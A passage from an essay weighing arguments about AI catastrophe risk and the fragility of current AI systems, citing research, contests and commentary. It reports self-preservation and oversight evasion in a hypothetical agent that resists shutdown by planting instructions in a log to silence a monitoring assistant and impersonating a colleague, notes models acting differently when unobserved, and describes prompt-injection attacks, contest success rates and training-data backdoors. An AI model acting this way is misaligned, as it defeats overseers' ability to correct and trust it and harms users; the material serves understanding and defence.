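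The writer Scott Alexander makes the same case from failed predictions about AI in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). The psychologist Steven Pinker holds, much as Bundy did, that an intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In 2022, early language models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there, and Pinker doubted larger models would do better. GPT-4 answered easily. In 2023, he pointed out that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon. By October 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander adds that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make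 the best political forecasts, often without special training in either, which suggests that something general is improving.

This record is a good reason to distrust any argument that AI will never do something because it cannot do it yet, but it does not show where progress will end. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason for it to do so just below human ability. Pinker's point about experiments also still holds, since a machine cannot learn the result of a test that nobody has run just by thinking. The need for experiments limits how fast an AI could gain power more than whether it could. Pinker has since returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from "AI doom".

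MIRI expects weaker AI to be worse than humans at some skills and better at others. On this view, a few superhuman skills could be enough to make an AI dangerous despite its weaknesses.

People who put loss of control first also reject the idea that a distant danger can wait. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of the objections, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence. Some skeptics compare worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the survey quotes a reply that a closer parallel would be planning to move humanity to Mars without asking what people would breathe there.

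### Aims that nobody knows how to set

Developers train an AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A program then gives the model an example, compares its answer with the right one and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. After billions of repetitions the model works, but nobody can predict from the weights how it will behave in a new situation. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that this is why Soares and Yudkowsky say AI is grown and not engineered.

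They compare training with evolution. Early humans who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but natural selection gave their descendants a taste for sweetness, not a desire for calories. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. In the same way, developers who reward an AI whenever people approve of its answers may produce a system that seeks signs of approval. With more power, it might find that drugging people produces more of those signs than helping them.

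*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview in which Hinton describes a somewhat different failure. He imagines an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton fears that AI pursues whatever goal people give it and does not have their well-being as its main concern. If he is right, greater intelligence might remove some of the danger, provided the machine also cared what people meant. MIRI doubts that developers can give a superintelligence a chosen goal at all. On its view, a system could understand perfectly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else.

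MIRI argues that developers cannot rely on testing to identify and discard dangerous systems, because a system that understood its position would behave well until it had a real chance to take over. It compares such testing to giving a candidate power in a board game, while he knows he is being watched, to learn whether he would abuse high office. Some models have already acted differently when they appeared to think nobody was observing them. This is a serious objection to relying on behaviour alone, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because good behaviour in a test is then only weak evidence against it. Settling the matter would require evidence from inside the models, and MIRI thinks the tools for obtaining it are far from adequate.

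### From wrong aims to power

The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not out of hostility. MIRI argues that a capable AI would likewise treat people who might switch it off or change its goal as obstacles. It would not need a survival instinct to do so, since an AI that is off cannot finish its task. Money and computing power would also help it with almost any goal. Ma reports that Hinton expects an AI much smarter than people to often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

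An AI without a body would at first have to act through people. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that it could pay them, persuade them, or steal their secrets and blackmail them. As an early example, they cite an AI account on X called Truth Terminal, which asked its audience for money to hire a server and, according to AI Frontiers, came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that an AI account can attract money, but not that it can recruit people to work against their own interests. Once it had people working for it, Soares and Yudkowsky suggest, the AI could hack the systems that run critical infrastructure and eventually control machinery and robots directly.

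Extinction could then be a side effect. Most people wish orangutans well, yet people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. Richards and colleagues expected a superintelligence to preserve people because it would need them. MIRI answers with the example of horses, which people kept in huge numbers only until cars and tractors did the work more cheaply. The comparison holds only once AI has replaced human labour, so the slow spread of robots still affects when this danger would arise.

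### No second attempt

People have made most technologies safe by letting them fail and correcting the fault. Hinton treats AI differently because humanity would get no second chance if it took over, 凤凰网 reports. MIRI adds that the methods that matter most would face their first real test only when a system was already powerful enough to take over.

People who put loss of control first also do not wait for a reliable probability, because the harm would be irreversible. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, calls predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, as CBS News reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction. He said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over, and that he uses a number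 to convey that the danger is serious.

Hinton's figures have varied. In April 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, according to MIRI. In September 2026 he told the BBC that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be silly to say 1%, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Such numbers are best read as rough expressions of worry. They can justify taking precautions, but deciding how much to sacrifice for those precautions requires something more precise.

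The proposed remedies vary as widely as the estimated odds. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence and an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down the most advanced projects. Hinton compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and wants independent evaluators to test models. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton has also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

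### Why the holders reject the comparison with Pascal

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026), the novelist Cory Doctorow calls worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". His title repeats the charge by Richards and colleagues that such worry gives weight to a negligible chance.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the chance of extinction from AI is not negligible. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely extinction was in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%, but nobody said one in a sextillion. Calculations with chances that small go wrong because people have no intuition for them and because countless other absurd possibilities are about as likely. Neither problem arises at 1%, which is the author's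 own reluctant guess and roughly the share of Americans in prison.

The author admits that the people who gave the higher figures are a skewed sample, because those who conclude that AI will kill everyone may be more likely to take jobs trying to prevent that than those who conclude it will only automate programming. But engineers who make malaria vaccines or electric aeroplanes would be baffled if asked whether their work might kill everybody. The author argues that if the people building a technology cannot rule that out, their uncertainty is itself a reason for strict regulation.

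A reader commenting on the essay raises a sharper objection. Some advocates want to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of the immense number of people who might live in the distant future. For them, the tiny probability is the chance that those people will ever exist, and a high risk of extinction soon makes that chance even smaller. The reader is right about this version of the argument, but the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act, as the reader accepts.

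The chance that a given action would make any difference is also small. A 10% risk of extinction does not mean that a donation or a new law has a 10% chance of preventing it. The reply to the wager charge is therefore most convincing when applied to the governments and companies that could change the course of AI development.

### The gaps Katja Grace found

Katja Grace, who takes the danger seriously, reduces the case for it to three claims in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk). The claims are that superhuman AI will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that systems with such goals will be able to take control of the future from humans. She finds gaps in each claim.

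**Will AI systems pursue goals in the dangerous sense?** The theory fits a perfect maximiser, which always takes whichever action scores highest by a fixed measure of value. A thermostat also has a goal of sorts, but it does not acquire resources to keep a room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks many useful machines could be more like the thermostat than the maximiser. A household robot might tidy reliably by following a vast set of rules about what to do in each situation, without looking for new ways to tidy the house. Buyers might prefer such machines, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

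Some theorists expect a system with inconsistent preferences to correct them until it becomes a maximiser. Grace offers a counterexample. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they remain circular if the system tries to fix them by valuing oranges and pears equally.

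MIRI's best answer is that, because plans keep going wrong, a system can finish a long project only if it notices obstacles, finds ways round them and keeps going, and that this persistence makes a goal dangerous. Since Grace wrote, companies have built agents because customers want long tasks done. The market has therefore moved towards what MIRI expected, but this does not show that agents must become perfect maximisers. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay on its blog, now states the argument more cautiously and claims only that *some* superhuman systems will pursue goals. One such system might be enough for people to lose control, but it would have to get past all the other systems still working for them.

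**Are small flaws in an AI's values fatal?** Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile. For example, a future designed without regard for boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks wrong too, but AI that learns to make faces from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. Its errors are small, and similarly small errors in values might be harmless. People's values also differ, but most people would not regard a future that followed a stranger's values as equivalent to extinction. Grace concludes that an AI's values need only be close enough to human ones.

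Her comparison has a weakness, which she partly acknowledges. When a model generates a picture of a face, only the picture matters, and anyone can inspect it. An AI's good answers in training might come from good values or from having worked out what its trainers want to see. In the second case, its real aims could be almost anything, and more training data might only make it better at pretending. Whether small flaws are survivable therefore depends on how often training produces this kind of pretence, which nobody knows.

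**Does intelligence bring power?** Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to knowledge and institutions that other people built. Even within one society, intelligence seems to bring only a limited advantage: people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann working on it. AI systems may also have no money or legal rights, and their owners will keep what they earn.

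The best reply to the comparison with a single genius is that a superintelligence would be more like a society. Developers can already run many copies of a model at once, and MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and get through about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to run fewer and faster ones. An AI's lack of legal rights is a better safeguard, though it would do little to stop a system that could steal money or persuade people to help it.

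Grace also observes that the whole argument seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do far more than any individual, and seek power, but people broadly keep them in check. Defenders of the argument can answer that corporations are made up of people, who may refuse orders or leak documents, and that AI may not be limited in this way. That is fair, but it means the danger comes from particular features of AI rather than from powerful goal-seeking systems in general.

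Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but says she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. The gaps she identifies weaken MIRI's 90% estimate much more than they weaken the claim that the danger deserves priority, which needs only a modest probability. A review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, similarly grants that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for people to flourish could kill everyone, but says Soares and Yudkowsky did too little to defend their other assumptions.

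### A case for people who distrust the industry

Many of the sharpest critics of AI companies regard all this as salesmanship. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* says much of the intellectual left considers it settled that language models understand nothing. It quotes a piece in The Nation, the American progressive magazine, that compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's.

In September 2026 the same magazine published an appeal to those readers, David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which criticises progressives who dismissed Jacob Coxon's resignation as a publicity stunt. Futrelle writes that nobody had clearly explained how a departing employee who attacks his company could be doing its marketing. He argues that a person can distrust OpenAI and Anthropic and still believe the warnings. Distrust makes the warnings more worrying, in his view, because a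 company that cuts corners on wages or privacy may also cut them on safety. His distrust also leaves him unimpressed by Amodei's proposals, since most of them would be voluntary.

He also gives people who do not believe in a takeover a reason to act. If a swarm of agents can break into computer systems without being asked, a criminal or hostile government could direct a similar swarm at government websites or the controllers that run water filtration plants.

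## The case that the two risks are one problem

Some researchers go further than Futrelle and call it a mistake to rank the dangers of weak AI against loss of control, because one contributes to the other. Together they make three connections, though no single writer makes all of them. Weak systems could cause a catastrophe by themselves. An AI escaping human control could exploit the same weaknesses that hackers and fraudsters exploit today. And many smaller harms could add up until society was unable to recover.

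### Narrow skill in a dangerous field

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model with powerful biological abilities would be enough for an expert to build a new biological weapon, even if the model lacked general intelligence. Many organisations are building such models, according to the article. Narrow skill would also be enough for large cyberattacks, or for helping an amateur build a dirty bomb.

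Chemistry shows how this might happen. A drug company trains a model to propose new molecules and predict which are poisonous, so that its chemists can discard them. Somebody could then use the same predictions to select the poisons. Other software works out the steps for making a molecule, which a person with a laboratory could follow. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites research by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether AI used for drug discovery could help to create compounds like the nerve agent VX. She sees this as a warning that such software lowers the technical barriers to making weapons.

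The model in this example does what its user asks, so nobody loses control of it. Nerve agents also do not spread from person to person as a disease does, so a weapon that threatened all of humanity would probably have to be a pathogen. Someone would still have to make and release it.

The drug model is dumb only in that it can do just one thing. It is very good at chemistry, and a worse model would be less of a threat. Bundy's early-warning system, by contrast, was dangerous because it might start a war by mistake. Governments could guard against the drug model by controlling who uses it, and against the warning system by keeping it disconnected from the missiles.

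Transformer concedes that loss of control, unlike these dangers, does depend on general AI. The article therefore gives people who doubt that general AI is coming a reason to fear catastrophe, but it does not show that misuse of narrow AI leads to loss of control. Loss of control may not depend on general AI in every case, however. The agents that attacked computer systems in July 2026 without being asked to could not do everything as well as people can, which suggests that a limited loss of control can come before general AI.

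### Openings that a thief and an AI could both use

An AI that people were trying to stop would need computers it could use and people who would help it or leave it alone. Suppose a company's engineers decide to shut down an agent that has been copying files against orders. The agent hides instructions in a log that the company's monitoring assistant reads, and the assistant stops raising alarms. The agent then calls the manager, imitating a colleague's voice, and says that a hospital depends on the service, so the manager postpones the shutdown. The agent has manipulated another AI and then a person. A thief could use the same two tricks to empty the company's bank account.

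A company that protected itself against the thief would therefore also hinder the agent, as Richards and colleagues argued about defences against scams. How much it would hinder the agent is uncertain, because a filter that stops most human attackers might fail against a system that can try thousands of variations in an hour.

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo considers how AI could do large-scale harm even if no system has goals of its own. He gives three reasons why a narrow system might become good at manipulating people, even if it could not out-argue them. Developers could collect plenty of data, because many people can give detailed feedback. The task is fairly self-contained, since influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world. The data would also stay useful, because human psychology changes slowly.

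Ngo distinguishes propaganda from what he calls mind-hacking, which would use powerful techniques on chosen people, such as a politician whom an interest group wants to control. He expects governments to act promptly against mind-hacking, because members of the elite would be the most valuable targets. Propaganda would use weaker techniques on whole populations and would be much harder to ban. It could inflame and divide voters until a would-be ruler could justify extreme measures. The ruling group could then shrink as AI did more of the work of keeping it in power, and it might never lose power.

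In this sequence, most people lose control to a few other people rather than to machines. That could still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, but preventing it would require limits on rulers as well as on AI. The sequence also depends on AI propaganda being much more persuasive than human propaganda, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, or so cheap that it doesn't need to be. Ngo calls his essay very speculative and does not regard every form of manipulation as a potential catastrophe. For example, he expects addiction to AI to be a large public health problem that many people manage to avoid.

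A commenter on Ngo's essay suggests that humans could lose control of their future without being tricked. Until now, human reasoning has been almost the only kind steering that future. Once machine reasoning can steer it too, the human share of influence will shrink, even if people benefit enormously.

### Many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is the possibility of a single abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that begins with one system able to reach almost everything. An accumulative risk comes from many systems that each cause smaller disruptions in part of society, much as countless small emissions together change the climate. The disruptions make one another worse and gradually weaken society, until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

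She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and linked them into networks that can attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and citizens no longer trust them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order, governments cannot organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

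The story involves no superintelligence, and most of its ingredients already exist in some form. It is less clear whether the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, but replies that the world is now far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the world recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that they last. The final blow in her story, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would also be a disaster even for a healthy society.

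*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without a single decisive event. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have much less reason to look after people.

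The process could begin when a firm replaces its accountants with AI because a rival has done so and cut its prices. Other firms follow, and the government collects less tax from workers and more from companies that run AI. The government comes to resemble that of an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. The companies use their profits to lobby against limits on automation. Later the government automates its police, so no officers remain who might refuse an order to break up a protest. People can still vote, but they have little other leverage over the government.

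A remedy in one area can worsen problems in another. If the state supports everyone whose job has disappeared, people depend more on a state that needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain rich but lose their influence over the economy, or might be unable to buy food and energy because AI businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread use of AI to people who cannot afford to survive.

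All this could happen while every AI system did what its owner asked, so research on making individual systems obey would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. But their argument has little to do with dumb AI, because the machines in it replace people by being cheaper or better at the work. It connects loss of control less with the fragility that worried Bundy than with job losses and political manipulation, which critics of extinction talk already worry about.

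### Evidence and missing resistance

A slow loss of influence would be hard to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice it until people had already given up their authority.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs in individuals. Using software that protects users' privacy, they searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or let the AI make personal decisions for them. Some users, for example, had Claude write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

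Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But that trend comes from conversations on which users had sent feedback, and the mix of such users may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. Developers use human approval to train models, so they could encourage this behaviour without intending to.

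The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and only in individuals. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how this harm could affect society. Before AI replaces people outright, people who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it. If the work of people who use AI reflects their own values less faithfully, more and more of the economy and culture will also reflect people's values less faithfully. The conversations don't show that this has happened.

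Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, through feedback loops that only make things worse. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them and respond, sometimes by organising against it. The growing opposition to data centres that Lennard described is a small example.

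Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI may help governments prevent protests. This explains how resistance could fail, but not why it would always fail, so Jedlička is right that the decline is not inevitable. But resistance might not make the future calm. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause sudden social upheaval, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run that ruins a sound bank.

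### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Researchers often call harms from present AI "near-term" and loss of control "long-term". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reconcile the camps focused on each, which he called "presentists" and "futurists". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that it is a mistake to treat the two camps' concerns as disconnected. Policies and collaborations developed for today's problems could affect how well society handles later ones. People working on today's problems could also learn from the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

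Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, find four separate distinctions behind the two labels:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to concentrate on problems that people understand fairly well or on more speculative ones.
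- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

A danger can be "near-term" in one respect and "long-term" in another, and each respect is a matter of degree. A biased algorithm in use today could make society more unequal for generations. Bundy's early-warning system would be a simple machine that did extreme harm. Hubinger's warning concerns far more advanced AI, but he was talking about the next ten years.

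The labels also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on that timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the problem at that point.

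The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends studying the next five to fifteen years. People who deal only with present harms tend to react after damage is visible, when it may be too late to change course. Those who prepare only for human-level AI have little to guide decisions today. In the years between, it may be possible to foresee problems and still have time to prevent them.

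### Measures that help against only one risk

Even if the two risks are connected, a government with a fixed budget still has to choose what to pay for. Better security for the computers that run a power grid would help against criminals, hostile states and runaway agents. Other measures help against only one of the two risks. If every hospital tested a sepsis tool on its own patients before relying on it, the tests could prevent deaths from infections the tool misses. The off switch that MIRI wants for the most advanced AI projects might stop a takeover.

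Kasirzadeh accepts that the two kinds of existential risk need different institutions. For decisive risks, she proposes central control and international monitoring, like the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She wants researchers to give both kinds of risk equal attention, but the connections between the risks do not show that equal attention is right.

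People who take both risks seriously can also disagree about priorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks matter but says superintelligence and human-level AI get too much attention while current models already need urgent regulation. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept every connection between the risks and reach the opposite conclusion.

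*Bridging the gap* proposes a partial solution from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Both camps could agree to secure the power grid without deciding which danger is worse, but such an agreement would not help them choose between the hospital tests and the off switch.

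## How easily today's AI systems are fooled

The choice between hospital tests and an off switch depends partly on how fragile AI systems are, because the tests are more useful if the systems often fail in use. The case for worrying about weak AI starts from the premise that these systems are fragile, but Bundy's evidence for this came from narrow systems from 2017 and earlier. Researchers have since attacked much stronger systems and counted how often the attacks worked. Others have measured what the best models can do when nobody is trying to fool them, and their results are hard to reconcile with calling those models dumb.

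### Why ordinary-looking inputs cause failures

Training rewards a system for right answers, however it arrives at them. Suppose a developer trains a program to tell cows from camels using thousands of photographs. Almost every cow stands on grass and almost every camel on sand, so the program can get nearly all the answers right by checking the colour of the ground. If someone then shows it a cow on a beach, it answers "camel", though a child would easily recognise the cow. The sepsis tool had a similar fault, since one of its clues was a doctor's prescription rather than a sign of the disease.

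The cow program failed without anyone trying to fool it, but an attacker can exploit the same kind of fault on purpose. If a program relies on details that people ignore, an attacker can change those details while the picture still looks the same to a person.

Language models can also be fooled because the user's instructions and the material the user wants help with both reach the model as text, and the model may confuse the two. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like ordinary marketing but contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A human secretary would know that an advertisement has no authority to give orders, but the assistant obeys, and the user gets a summary with no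 sign that anything is missing.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

If enough skill made AI systems hard to fool, the best Go programs should be hard to fool. They are far stronger than any human, the rules of Go never change, and they learned by playing opponents that were trying to beat them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it outplays every human. They won by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same trick worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. The weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

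Two years later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training the program on hand-constructed examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the improved program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the old one. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples of the attack, but not what made it work.

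The attacks on the Go program are strong evidence that a skilled system can still be fragile, because Go is one of the easiest places to build a defence. They are weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed elsewhere, because the attackers could practise against a program that stayed the same while they learned. A fraudster probing a bank's private system usually cannot do that, though anyone can practise on a public chatbot.

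### Cars that are safer than people and still get stuck

Driverless cars are narrow systems whose failures, unlike a lost game of Go, can kill people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest public record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas at average crash rates.

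A company's figures about its own safety need checking, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has done some of that checking. It compared 50 million miles of Waymo driving between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same four cities. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes, although Austin was an exception.

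The comparison still depends on Waymo's cooperation, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but its competitors do not. Without that mileage, outsiders cannot calculate how often the competitors' cars crash per mile, so Waymo's record does not show that driverless cars in general are safe.

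The failures tend to happen in unusual situations. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at four miles per hour and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. His foot was not broken, but most human drivers would have moved the car as soon as he shouted.

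Waymo's record weakens the common inference that a fragile system must be a dangerous one. A self-driving system can fail in ways that no sensible person would and still hurt fewer people than the drivers it replaces, because human drivers get tired, drunk and distracted. People who call weak AI dangerous therefore have to compare it with what people would do in its place. Waymo does well in that comparison on the roads where it operates, while the sepsis tool does badly.

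Fragility makes machine failures harder to contain. When a person misjudges a flooded road, the error is limited to one driver, but Waymo's cars share their software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the whole fleet may do the same.

### How often hidden instructions work

General-purpose agents also face people who want them to fail. The best evidence on prompt injection comes from two public contests run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and government institutes. Contestants won money by getting agents in simulated settings to do forbidden things, such as disclosing another patient's medical records.

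| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) | Dziemian and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

Contestants broke every model in both contests. In the first, they eventually got each model to commit every kind of violation on the list. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for requests typed directly into the chat. Vulnerability to hidden instructions is a serious weakness in a system whose job is to read documents.

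The second contest defined success more strictly. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

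These rates are higher than a real attacker could expect from a single attempt. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a criminal would usually have to guess. For most of the models, the organisers also switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Reasoning may help, since one Chinese model, Kimi K2, resisted somewhat better with it.

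On the other hand, an attacker can keep trying. Throughout the contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, even against the most resistant models. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.995ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would pass 50% at about 140 attempts. In practice they are not, because an attack that has failed once will often fail again. But an attacker needs only one success, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that a busy agent may process thousands of outside messages a day.

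Models also share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. They conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and that developers should also limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from directing it. For example, an email assistant that cannot delete or forward anything without its user's approval does much less damage when an advertisement fools it. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice on phishing.

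### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models generally do better against known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all the models and on some that had not taken part. Of these attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Later Anthropic models show the same trend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, the model did at least as well as its predecessor on every prompt-injection test the company reported.

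The Gemini comparison favors the newer model because the 2,679 attacks included some that people had already made to work on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. The defended Go programs also looked much safer until someone trained a new attacker against them. Anthropic's results come from tests the company chose and ran on its own product. The improvement may be real, but its size against a determined new attacker is unknown.

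The two contests also don't show whether models have become harder to fool. Around 3% of attempts succeeded in each, but the second contest used different models and scenarios and required the attack to stay hidden.

More capable models do not seem to be automatically harder to fool. Across the 13 models in the second contest, those that scored higher on difficult science questions were fooled slightly less often, but the correlation (−0.31) was weak enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both answered about 85% of the questions correctly, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not proportionally harder to fool. Within a single family, the more capable model often resists better, as with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Resistance probably depends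 on how a company trains its models, so companies can improve it, but they have to work on it separately from general ability.

A model trained to ignore strangers' hidden instructions may still comply when its own user openly asks for help with a crime. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

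### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere with a model before anyone uses it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Someone could plant documents that teach the model to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears in its input. Security researchers call this a backdoor, because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

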